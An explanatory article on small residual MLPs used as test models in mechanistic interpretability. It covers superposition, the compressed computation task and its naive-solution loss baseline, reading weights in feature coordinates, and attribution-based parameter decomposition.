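# Residual MLPs as test models for mechanistic interpretability

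## What is a residual MLP, and which ones do interpretability researchers train?

A residual multilayer perceptron, or residual MLP, is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. It is roughly a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) without the attention layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, train very small residual MLPs as test models. They pick a task that seems to determine what the network's internal mechanisms should be, train a network on it, and check whether an interpretability method recovers those mechanisms.

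Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the models that later papers keep returning to. (Engineers also use the name "residual MLP" for networks that classify images or make predictions from tables of data. Those belong to a different line of work, where the aim is accuracy and nobody chooses the task for the sake of knowing the mechanism.)

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

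A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In these models that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and the network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

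A weight matrix is the table that holds the weights of a whole layer. An MLP layer has two of them. The input weights, W_in, have one row per neuron and turn the incoming vector into one sum for each neuron. The output weights, W_out, have one column per neuron and turn the neurons' activations back into a vector. In an ordinary MLP this new vector is all that the next layer gets. A residual connection changes that: the network adds the new vector to the old one and passes on the total. If r_l is the running vector before layer l, the update is

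$$r_{l+1} = r_l + W_{out}^{l}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}^{l}\, r_l).$$

Suppose the running vector is (0.5, −0.2, 0) and the layer has a single neuron. The neuron's input weights pick out the first number, and its output weights add twice its activation to the third. The neuron computes ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, so the vector becomes (0.5, −0.2, 1.0). If the first number were −0.5, the ReLU would return zero and the vector would not change.

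The running vector has a name, the residual stream, and most of the vocabulary around it comes from work on transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with the input weights and "writes" to it by adding the result of the output weights. At any depth, then, the stream is just the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. (Adding instead of replacing is older than transformers. The same paper traces it to highway networks and LSTMs, and from there to the residual networks of image recognition.)

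An embedding matrix turns the raw input into the stream's starting vector, and an unembedding matrix turns the stream's final vector into the output.

A transformer has all of this and several things more. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it keeps a separate residual stream for each token. Each of its blocks makes two updates, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes as

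$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k).$$

Here H collects the streams of all the tokens side by side. The attention step moves information between the tokens' streams. The MLP step processes each token separately, so removing the attention step and keeping a single token leaves the residual MLP's update. A transformer also rescales the input each layer takes from the stream (layer normalisation), and its embedding is trained, whereas the toy models below have a fixed one.

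The toy model also differs from a transformer in its ratio of neurons to stream dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, one MLP layer in a transformer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The standard toy model has 50 neurons and a stream of 1,000 dimensions, so it is short of neurons rather than space in the stream.

Researchers study the MLP half alone partly because it has been harder to understand. The 2021 paper made the opposite simplification, studying transformers with attention layers and no MLP layers. It reported much less success in understanding MLPs and called their omission a major weakness of the work. The usual difficulty is that a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time explains little of what the network does.

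### Superposition, and the toy models of 2022

The leading explanation for those muddled neurons is superposition, and the residual MLPs are derived from the small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained to demonstrate it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the term is hard to define satisfactorily. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features, which are the numbers fed into the network, each independent of the others.

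The features in those experiments are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time. When a feature is active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparsity makes superposition possible. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere somewhat, meaning that when one is active, others look faintly active too. If features are rarely active, they rarely interfere, and a ReLU can filter out much of the faint noise.

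The basic model squeezes a list of n features x through a smaller number of dimensions m and tries to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T} W x + b),$$

where W is a weight matrix with m rows and n columns and b is a vector of constants. With five features and two dimensions, a network that trains on dense data keeps the two most important features and drops the other three. As the data get sparser, the network starts to fit in the extra features, at angles to one another.

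The 2022 paper also tested whether a network can calculate with features in this crowded format, as well as store them. The first attempt failed in a way that helps explain later designs. It put ReLU neurons in the middle of the network, but the network was still trained only to copy its input. Copying doesn't require ReLUs, and training tended to produce networks that bypassed them, for instance by using large positive biases to keep every neuron in the range where a ReLU has no effect. The task was therefore changed to computing the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing this exactly, with separate neurons for each feature, takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can serve 20 features. The network had 40 neurons for 100 features. Once the features were sparse enough, neurons began to serve several features at once.

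A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among functions. Elhage and colleagues had difficulty measuring this in their 2022 experiment. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so they could not compare the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) across their models. They also gave the features very unequal importance, so the network could neglect most of them with little increase in loss. The residual MLPs are trained with equal weight on every feature, and their loss can be compared with a reference value.

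### The standard family

Braun and colleagues wanted their one-layer model to perform more computations than it has neurons, because they thought networks trained on realistic tasks may often do so.

The input is a list of 100 features. Each is active with probability 0.01, in which case it takes a random value between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. On average one feature is active at a time. (By simple arithmetic, about 37% of inputs have no active feature at all, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more.) The embedding W_E assigns each feature a random direction of length 1 in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and training never changes these directions. A single MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and writes back to it. The unembedding is the embedding's transpose, so output number i measures how far the final stream points along the direction of feature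 i. The target for that output is

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i),$$

and the loss is the mean squared error.

The odd-looking x_i in the target is there because the residual connection delivers it anyway. Written out in full, the network's output is

$$\hat{y} = W_U W_E\, x + W_U W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in} W_E\, x).$$

The first term bypasses the neurons and maps the features into the residual stream and back out, which gives approximately x. The MLP still has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features with 50 neurons.

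The residual stream deliberately has 1,000 dimensions for only 100 features. In principle, each feature could have its own perpendicular direction, with 900 dimensions to spare, so the stream doesn't need superposition. But the embedding uses random directions, which are only nearly perpendicular. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions (one over the square root of 1,000), compared with 0.1 in 100 dimensions. Braun and colleagues found that with the wide stream, most of the noise in the outputs came from the MLP, which was the part they wanted to study. This was not the case with 100 dimensions. They kept the embedding fixed to make training simpler and the baseline easier to calculate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) explain in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* that random directions keep the features from lining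 up with the coordinate axes, which makes the model a more realistic and harder test of the methods it was meant to try out.

Those methods are parameter decompositions, which split a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights. The aim is for any one input to need only a few parts, and ideally for each part to be one mechanism. A mechanism in a real network may well span several layers, so Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer version with the same task and the same 50 neurons, 25 in each layer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) added a three-layer version as a harder case. It has 17 neurons in each layer, because 50 doesn't divide evenly by three, and two more features than the two-layer version.

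| Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Features | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | Braun and colleagues |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Braun and colleagues |
| 3 | 17 | 51 | 102 | Bushnaq and colleagues |

All three have a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and twice as many functions to compute as neurons. In a language model, a later layer can build on an earlier layer's results. The task here doesn't require that, even in the deeper versions. Each function needs only one ReLU, so the layers can split the functions between them.

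Braun and colleagues called what their model does "compressed computation" instead of "computation in superposition". They suspected that the model's solutions depended less on input sparsity than computation in superposition should. Experiments to test this proved more complicated than expected, so they used a separate term and left the question open.

### The naive solution and its loss

The naive solution to this task uses one neuron for each of the first 50 features to compute that feature's ReLU exactly, and ignores the other 50. It does badly, and its loss is easy to calculate.

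Take a feature that the MLP ignores. The residual connection still supplies x_i, so the whole error is the missing ReLU(x_i). When the feature is active, its value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. For negative values the ReLU is zero and nothing is missing. For positive values the squared error is x². The average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2}\int_{0}^{1}x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.1667.$$

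Half the features have a loss of 1/6 each and the other half have no loss, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. This is the loss per *active* feature. The raw mean squared error is this loss multiplied by the activation probability, or about 0.00083 when the probability is 0.01. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) divides the raw error by the activation probability, which allows models with different sparsities to be plotted on one chart with a single reference line.

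Under squared error, the simplest way of sharing neurons between features doesn't improve on a loss of 0.0833. Suppose two features share one neuron, which reads both with weight 1 and writes to both outputs with weight c. When only one feature is active, at a positive value x, its own output falls short by (1 − c)x and the other output is wrong by cx. The squared errors sum to ((1 − c)² + c²)x², which is smallest at c = ½, where it equals x²/2. That is half the error from ignoring a feature, but it now applies to all 100 features, so the average is still 1/12, or about 0.0833.

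So a loss below 0.0833 seems to indicate a more sophisticated method, and the trained one-layer model does get below it. This was the main reason to think that the model computes in superposition, but Bhagat and colleagues dispute that interpretation. They also warn that the 0.0833 figure they derive holds only when the MLP's targets include no contribution from the small overlaps between the random embedding directions. The original model has those overlaps, so the line on the chart is only an approximate baseline.

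### How well does anyone know the mechanisms?

Researchers use such artificial models because they need a known correct answer to test an interpretability method against. A decomposition method applied to a language model will return a list of parts that may look sensible, but nobody can compare them with the true parts, and it isn't settled that true parts exist. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which applies parameter decomposition to language models, remarks in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. A toy model avoids this problem if its designers can say beforehand what the right decomposition is.

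Researchers know the mechanisms of some residual MLPs with more certainty than others. They are most certain when the weights were set by hand, as in a small two-layer residual MLP that Braun and colleagues built. Its input is a number x between 0 and 5, together with four on-off switches. Each switch turns on one of four wavy functions of x, and each function has its own ten neurons, which approximate it with straight-line pieces. Hand-set weights may not resemble trained ones, however, and Braun and colleagues suspected that this was why their method was so hard to get working on this network.

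The ground truth for a trained network has to be argued for, and the argument is fairly strong for the 2022 model of superposition. When only feature c is active, setting every column of W except column c to zero barely changes the output. The matrices that each keep just one column of W add up to W, and each is about as simple as a matrix can be. Even so, Braun and colleagues called these matrices only "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth.

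The mechanisms in compressed computation models are less certain. The task consists of 100 separate functions, each of one input, so researchers presume that the network contains 100 mechanisms, one for each function. But training only minimizes the loss, and a network that had learned the naive solution would contain 50 mechanisms for the same task. Braun and colleagues were able to check that their trained model had not learned that solution. When any one feature has the value 1, the model's output for it is about 1.6, where the right answer is 2, and this is much the same for all 100 features. The network therefore does something for every function, but its outputs can't show how its weights are divided into mechanisms.

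Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure what the ground-truth mechanisms in the output weights, W_out, were. One possibility was a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions, which carries that function's result back to the residual stream. The other was a single large mechanism that carries all 50 neurons' activations back together, whichever feature is active. The task is compatible with both. Of the first two decomposition methods applied to these models, one supported separate mechanisms and the other supported a single one.

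## Why are each layer's input and output weights convenient to study?

In a residual MLP, every layer reads from the same vector and writes back to it. Researchers can therefore express each layer's weights in terms of the input features and compare neurons from different layers directly, before applying any decomposition method. They can then check a proposed division of the weights into mechanisms against these results, although the results don't determine how the weights divide.

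### The output as a sum

Take the two-layer model, and write a¹ and a² for the activations of its layers (the values that come out of the ReLUs). The stream starts as the embedded input, W_E x. Each layer adds one term to it, so the final stream is

$$r_3 = W_E\,x + W_{out}^{1}\,a^{1} + W_{out}^{2}\,a^{2}.$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part, so the network's output is a sum as well:

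$$\hat{y} = W_U W_E\,x + W_U W_{out}^{1}\,a^{1} + W_U W_{out}^{2}\,a^{2}.$$

If output 7 is too high, a researcher can compute the three terms separately to see which one is causing the error. Every term stays in the sum, so a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its negative.

The input to layer 2 splits in the same way. Before the ReLU, its neurons receive

$$W_{in}^{2}\,r_2 = W_{in}^{2} W_E\,x + W_{in}^{2} W_{out}^{1}\,a^{1}.$$

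The matrix W_in² W_E has one row for each of the 25 neurons in layer 2 and one column for each of the 100 features. Its entries are the weights from each feature directly to each layer 2 neuron, bypassing layer 1. The 25-by-25 matrix W_in² W_out¹ gives the weight from each layer 1 neuron to each layer 2 neuron. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues called such layer-to-layer products "virtual weights", because they act as direct connections between two layers, however many layers separate them.

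Interpretability researchers mostly take this additive view from that 2021 paper, but *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) had already written the vector at any depth as the starting vector plus the outputs of all preceding blocks. This holds only if nothing else changes the vector between additions. The original networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) did not meet this condition because they applied each block's second ReLU after the addition. Elhage and colleagues added the habit of multiplying out the weights to explain what a network does, and they acknowledged that much of the mathematics was implicit or explicit in earlier papers.

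A plain MLP offers nothing comparable. With two hidden layers, its output is

$$\hat{y} = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,x)).$$

In an MLP without residual connections, the input reaches layer 2 only after passing through layer 1's ReLUs, so no product of weight matrices gives the strength with which a layer 2 neuron reads feature 7. Similarly, a layer 1 neuron affects the output only through layer 2, so no product gives the amount it adds to output 7. Neuron positions also don't correspond between layers, because shuffling layer 1's neurons and rearranging W_1 and W_2 to match leaves the function unchanged.

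### Putting every layer in feature coordinates

The raw weights of a residual MLP aren't readable, because each row of W_in has 1,000 numbers, one per dimension of the stream, and the features lie along random directions in that space. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the entries of W_in but leaves the product W_in W_E the same, because the rotations of the two matrices cancel. The individual entries of W_in therefore mean little, and it is better to study the products.

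There are two such products for each layer:

- W_in W_E has a row for each neuron and a column for each input feature. Each entry is the number by which the neuron multiplies that feature before the ReLU.
- W_U W_out has a row for each output and a column for each neuron. Each entry is the amount that the neuron adds to that output per unit of activation.

Elhage and colleagues had described the same two products for the neurons of a one-layer transformer, with tokens in place of features. They warned that the output-side product captures a neuron's full effect on the network's output only in the last MLP layer. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the output indirectly, by changing the inputs to later layers.

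In the toy models, the unembedding is the embedding's transpose, so "reading feature 7" and "writing to output 7" use the same direction in the stream. The labels 1 to 100 also mean the same thing in every layer. One can therefore put the matrices of a two-layer model together and treat its 50 neurons as a single list. Braun and colleagues do this in their plots, where neurons 0 to 24 belong to the first layer and 25 to 49 to the second.

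Translating the weights into feature coordinates loses some information. The 100 feature directions span only 100 of the residual stream's 1,000 dimensions, so a neuron in layer 1 could write a signal into the other 900 for layer 2 to read. That signal would not appear in feature coordinates, only in the layer-to-layer product W_in² W_out¹.

### The neuron contribution

Braun and colleagues combine the two products into one number for each neuron and feature, which they call the neuron's contribution. For feature i, the list of contributions is

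$$(W_{U[i,:]}\,W_{out}) \odot (W_{in}\,W_{E[:,i]}),$$

where W_U[i,:] is row i of the unembedding, W_E[:,i] is column i of the embedding, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The left-hand list holds the strength with which each neuron writes to output i, and the right-hand list the strength with which it reads feature i. A neuron that reads feature 7 but doesn't write to output 7 plays no part in computing the function for feature 7, and its contribution is zero.

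Suppose that feature i is the only active feature in a one-layer model without biases, and that it has the value 1. A neuron with a positive read weight r then has activation r. If its write weight is w, its contribution to output i is rw. Neurons with negative read weights have activation zero, so the contributions of the neurons with positive read weights add up to exactly what the layer adds to output i. When x_i = −1, only the neurons with negative read weights are active.

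To compute the ReLU of feature i perfectly, a layer would thus need contributions that sum to 1 over the feature's positive readers and to 0 over its negative readers. In the trained one-layer model, the positive readers contribute only about 0.6 to the output of about 1.6 at x_i = 1.

Multiplying a neuron's read and write weights hides the sign of the read weight, which matters here. A neuron that reads feature i with weight −1 and writes with weight −1 has a contribution of +1, the same as a neuron that reads and writes with +1. But the neuron with negative weights fires only when the feature is below zero, and it then pushes the output down when the ReLU should return zero. Braun and colleagues reasonably treat a large positive contribution as a sign that the neuron plays an important role for feature i, but that role can be harmful.

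### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose there are three features and a stream of three dimensions, and that the embedding is the identity matrix, so feature 1 simply is dimension 1. A single layer has two neurons:

- Neuron A reads with weights (1, 0, 0.5) and writes with weights (1, 0, 0.5).
- Neuron B reads with weights (0, 1, 0.5) and writes with weights (0, 1, 0.5).

The task is the usual one, so the layer ought to add ReLU(x_i) to each output i. Multiplying each read weight by the matching write weight gives the contributions:

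| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | Sum needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

It looks as if features 1 and 2 each have their own neuron, while the two neurons share feature 3 and get halfway to the right answer for it. That seems better than the naive solution, which would leave out feature 3.

If x_3 = 1 and the other features are zero, both neurons have activation 0.5. Neuron A writes (0.5, 0, 0.25) and neuron B writes (0, 0.5, 0.25), so the layer adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the stream. Output 3 receives 0.5, as predicted from the contributions. But outputs 1 and 2 also receive 0.5 each, although their features are inactive, and no entry in the table shows this.

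The leakage is missing because a contribution pairs the reading of feature i only with the writing to output i. To see the rest, one has to multiply the matrices in full:

$$W_U W_{out} W_{in} W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows what the layer adds to the three outputs when one feature has the value 1. The sums of contributions are the diagonal, and everything off the diagonal is leakage. (With negative weights the ReLU would switch some neurons off, and this matrix would no longer match the layer's output.)

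In this example, the layer that appears to compute something for every feature has a higher loss than the naive solution because of leakage. Its squared error is 0.25 when only feature 1 is active at 1, because 0.5 leaks onto output 3. The error is also 0.25 for feature 2, and it is 0.75 for feature 3, where all three outputs are off by 0.5. The total is 1.25. The naive solution makes no error on features 1 and 2 and an error of 1 on feature 3, for a total of 1. Contributions can show which neurons take part in computing a function, but not whether sharing those neurons lowers the loss.

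### What the weights leave open

Neuron A has a role in computing both feature 1 and feature 3, and its weights alone don't separate the two roles. In a trained model, most of the numbers in such a table are small, and some are by-products of the slight overlap between embedding directions. For example, a neuron that reads and writes only along the direction of feature 5 will also have small read and write weights, positive or negative, for each of the other features. Braun and colleagues say that the contributions in their trained model can contain this general sort of interference from the overlapping mechanisms of other features, so they don't want a decomposition to reproduce the contributions perfectly. The value of a small contribution isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to the mechanism for feature i or comes from another one.

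The read and write weights also have no fixed scale. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). If neuron A read with (2, 0, 1) and wrote with (0.5, 0, 0.25), the layer would compute the same function. We therefore can't use read weights alone to say that one neuron reads feature 3 more strongly than another. Neuron A's contribution to feature 3, the product of its read and write weights, is still 0.25 because the factors of 2 and ½ cancel, which is a good reason to prefer the product to either weight alone.

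Whether a neuron passes anything on depends on the whole input. In the worked example, if x_3 is still 1 but x_1 is −1, neuron A receives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and its ReLU returns zero. Output 3 then gets only the 0.25 from neuron B. The weights from feature 3 through neuron A haven't changed, but they contribute nothing to the output for this input.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes a general difficulty with ReLU layers, which the toy models use. A ReLU layer multiplies each output of a linear map by one if the neuron is on and by zero if it is off. Finding out which neurons are on requires running the input through the layer, so an explanation that relies on this information presupposes the computation it was meant to explain. Sharkey recommends bilinear layers instead, which have no ReLU and multiply two linear functions of the input together.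 Each output is then a sum over pairs of inputs, with coefficients that can be calculated from the weights alone.

The problem grows with depth. If the layers were linear, with layer l adding A_l r to the stream, the two-layer network would expand completely:

$$\hat{y} = W_U W_E x + W_U A_1 W_E x + W_U A_2 W_E x + W_U A_2 A_1 W_E x.$$

If both layers of a two-layer residual network were linear, its output would be a sum with one term for each route from input to output: past both layers, through one of them, or through both. A network with L layers has 2^L routes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* why this decomposition fails for real networks. Layer 2 applies its nonlinear function to the sum of the embedded input and layer 1's output, and the result doesn't separate into a part due to each. For example, if a neuron receives 0.6 from the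 input and −0.5 from layer 1, its ReLU returns 0.1, whereas applying ReLU to each part separately would give 0.6 and 0.

Chen and colleagues recover separate routes by approximating each nonlinear function with polynomials. This leaves a remainder that generally doesn't vanish, however many terms they include. Their derivation also assumes smooth functions, but a ReLU has a corner at zero. The exact expansion of a ReLU network therefore stops at one term per layer.

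Later layers also read earlier layers' errors. Suppose we add a second layer to the worked example with a single neuron C, which reads only from dimension 1 and writes only to dimension 1, both with weight 1. In feature coordinates, C has no connection to feature 3. But when x_3 = 1, layer 1 has already leaked 0.5 onto dimension 1. Neuron C reads this as if feature 1 were weakly active and adds another 0.5, so output 1 is 1.0 when it should be 0. The layer-to-layer product reveals this risk because it shows that C reads neuron A with weight 1.

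In deeper models, a neuron's contributions also no longer match exactly what it adds to the output, even when only one feature is active. After layer 1, dimension 3 of the stream holds 1.5 instead of 1, so a layer 2 neuron that reads feature 3 has a higher activation than its read weight alone would give. For the two- and three-layer models, a list of contributions therefore describes only direct connections.

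Layer 2 could instead use the leak by reading the error and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in transformers, where some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights. They suggested that these neurons may delete information from the residual stream. Such a neuron would contribute negatively to the features it reads.

### How independent are the layers of a residual network?

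Writing the output as a sum makes it natural to study one layer at a time, and some early experiments made this seem safe. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a plain network, a 15-layer version of VGG, reduced its accuracy to chance. Their residual network had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, and when they deleted a block, the stream passed that point unchanged. Deleting a block that shrinks the image had a small effect, and deleting any other single block made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, and was still around 0.2 with ten gone. Swapping the order of blocks also raised the error only gradually.

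Veit and colleagues explained this by counting the routes from input to output. A residual network with n blocks has 2^n routes, and deleting one block removes half of them, while deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only route. They concluded that the routes in a residual network don't depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers are combined.

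The deletion results also fit another explanation. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) describes a view on which the blocks within a stage of the network all work on one representation. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others refine it in small steps. On this view, removing one step does little harm, whether or not the network contains anything like an ensemble. Deletion experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations because both predict mild damage.

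Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested the additive reading of the routes. They ran two standard residual image classifiers with every possible combination of blocks switched on or off. The smaller network had 8 blocks, giving 256 combinations, which they ran on 10,000 images. The larger had 16 blocks, giving 65,536 combinations, which they ran on 1,000 images. If each reduced network gave the contribution of separate routes, adding or averaging the outputs should roughly restore the full network's answer. But the average agreed with the full network on the most likely class for 0.6% of images in the smaller network and 2.5% in the larger.

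A set of interaction terms does add up exactly. The interaction between two layers is the output with both on, minus the output with each one on alone, plus the output with neither. In the worked example with neuron C, when x_3 = 1, output 1 is 1.0 with both layers on, 0.5 with layer 1 alone, and 0 with layer 2 alone or with neither. The interaction is therefore 1.0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, which exists only because C reads layer 1's leak. Yan and colleagues extended this to groups of any size and found that the total squared size of the interactions peaked at groups of five blocks in the smaller network and ten in the larger.

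Part of that is due to the number of possible groups, since 8 blocks form 56 groups of five but only 8 groups of one. The measurement also relies on running the networks with most of their blocks switched off, which never happened in training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with blocks that work independently. Smaller updates should make the blocks more independent, because in a theoretical model with smooth functions, scaling every update by a small factor λ shrinks a k-block interaction at least as fast as λ^k. When Yan and colleagues scaled down the updates in the trained networks, the interactions shifted towards smaller groups, but the networks' predictions also changed substantially.

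They also found that the largest interactions varied between images, apart from a core that many images shared. In their work on parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues cite the 2016 deletion experiments to support their premise that any one input needs only some of a network's mechanisms. The newer results fit that premise, but they are evidence against treating a whole block as the unit that a network uses or doesn't use. Braun and colleagues' method doesn't treat blocks this way, since its parts can span several layers.

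## What did attribution-based decomposition find in these models?

In the one-layer residual MLP, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) found roughly one component for each of the 100 features, and each component used the same neurons as the trained network does for that feature. Braun and colleagues got similar but less tidy results in the two-layer model, where components spanned both layers. Both results required careful tuning, and the researchers could tell when the tuning was right only because they already knew what to expect.

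### Why decompose the weights?

Most earlier attempts to decompose a network focused on its activations. In sparse dictionary learning, the most popular approach when Braun and colleagues wrote, researchers record the activations at some layer and train a second model to express each of them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction represents one feature. But a larger dictionary divides the same features more finely, and the method gives no reason to choose any particular size.

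Suppose a layer only applies one linear map to its input. A dictionary can describe this layer with more and more specialised entries. If we split the weights instead, the parts must add up to the layer's weights, and a single part containing the whole map is enough. Splitting that part further gains nothing, because every input would then need all the pieces.

Braun and colleagues also wanted a method that could follow a mechanism across layers. Activations at one layer are the results of computation up to that point, while the weights do the computing. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, the weights that implement it may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but they still make up one vector in parameter space, the space in which each weight is one coordinate. In the one-layer residual MLP, W_in and W_out have 50,000 entries each, so the network is a point in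 a space of 100,000 dimensions. A component is another vector of the same length. (APD leaves the embedding, the unembedding and any biases whole.)

There are endlessly many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Braun and colleagues set three criteria for a good one:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
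- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. They measure this by the rank of its matrices, which is the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes to one direction.

A decomposition can be useless if it lacks faithfulness, minimality or simplicity. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and minimal, but that component is as complex as the original network. Splitting the network into individual neurons is faithful and simple, but it is not minimal when neurons serve several features at once, because each input then uses many neurons.

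The last two criteria come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. If C is the number of components, the cost in bits of describing what the network does on input x is

$$L_{MDL}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{in use}} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

Here P_{c,l} is component c's share of weight matrix l. The first term is the number of bits needed to name the component, about 7 if there are 130 components. The second adds α bits for each unit of rank. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take fewer bits as a single component, because one name covers both. If they often act separately, merging them wastes bits, because the description of an input that uses only one piece has to include both.

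Researchers still have to choose how finely to divide a network, which they do by setting α. At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and at very large values every component has rank one. The requirement that the components sum to the network's weights narrows this choice.

### The algorithm, step by step

Gradient descent can't minimise this quantity directly, because counts and ranks change in jumps. APD minimises smoother substitutes instead. It starts from C random components and updates them with three losses.

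The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the components with the target network's weights θ*, entry by entry:

$$L_{faithfulness} = \sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^{*}_{l,i,j} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2,$$

where i and j are the row and column in matrix l. It is zero when the components add up exactly.

This is also why the method uses so much memory. Each component is as large as the full set of parameters being decomposed, so 130 components hold 13 million numbers to decompose 100,000 parameters. If the number of components had to grow in proportion to the network, memory use would grow with the square of the parameter count, which Braun and colleagues give as the worst case. They expected that restricting components to low rank and few layers would reduce memory use. The company Goodfire later scaled parameter decomposition to full language models using a different method.

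The next job is to find out which components matter on a given input. Removing them in every possible combination would take far too many runs, so APD estimates the effect from gradients. It runs the network once on x, calculates how sensitive each output f_o is to each weight, and combines those sensitivities with the component's own weights:

$$A_c(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\big(g_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

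Here g_o(x) is the gradient of output o with respect to the weights. Its dot product with P_c estimates how much output o would change if component c were removed. The component's attribution, A_c(x), is the root mean square of these estimates over all d_L outputs.

The estimate can be twice the true effect, as a small example shows. A neuron reads a feature with weight 1 and writes to the output with weight 1, so when the feature is 1, the output is 1. If one component holds both weights, removing it lowers the output by 1. The gradient with respect to each weight is also 1, so the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2. It counts the effect twice because each gradient measures one weight's influence with the other weight held fixed. This may not matter, since APD only needs to rank the components and the formula may overestimate the others in the same way.

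A worse case is a neuron that receives 0.4 from one component and −0.5 from another. The ReLU returns zero and the gradient through it is zero, so neither component gets any credit, yet removing the second would switch the neuron on. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers, explained in *41*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), that gradient attributions can fail similarly in attention layers. When a layer attends almost entirely to one token, small changes to the weights barely affect the output, although removing the weights could change it a lot. Sharkey said the team was keen to replace gradient attributions. Bushnaq and colleagues later listed them among APD's main faults, along with its high memory use and its sensitivity to settings.

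APD then keeps only the components with the highest attributions. The researcher chooses k, the average number of components per input, and APD selects the highest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so that one input can use more components than another. For each input it adds up the selected components to make a reduced network,

$$\kappa(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\,P_c,$$

where s_c(x) is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the others. A second forward pass runs this reduced network on the same input, and the minimality loss is the distance D between the two outputs:

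$$L_{minimality}(x) = D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta^{*}),\ f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big).$$

For the residual MLPs, D is the mean squared error. k fixes the number of selected components, so this loss doesn't count them, despite its name. It trains them to reproduce the original model's output. Sharkey described how this leads to specialisation. If two components each hold part of the mechanism for feature 1, one will usually have a slightly higher attribution when that feature is active. That component is selected and updated, so its lead tends to grow.

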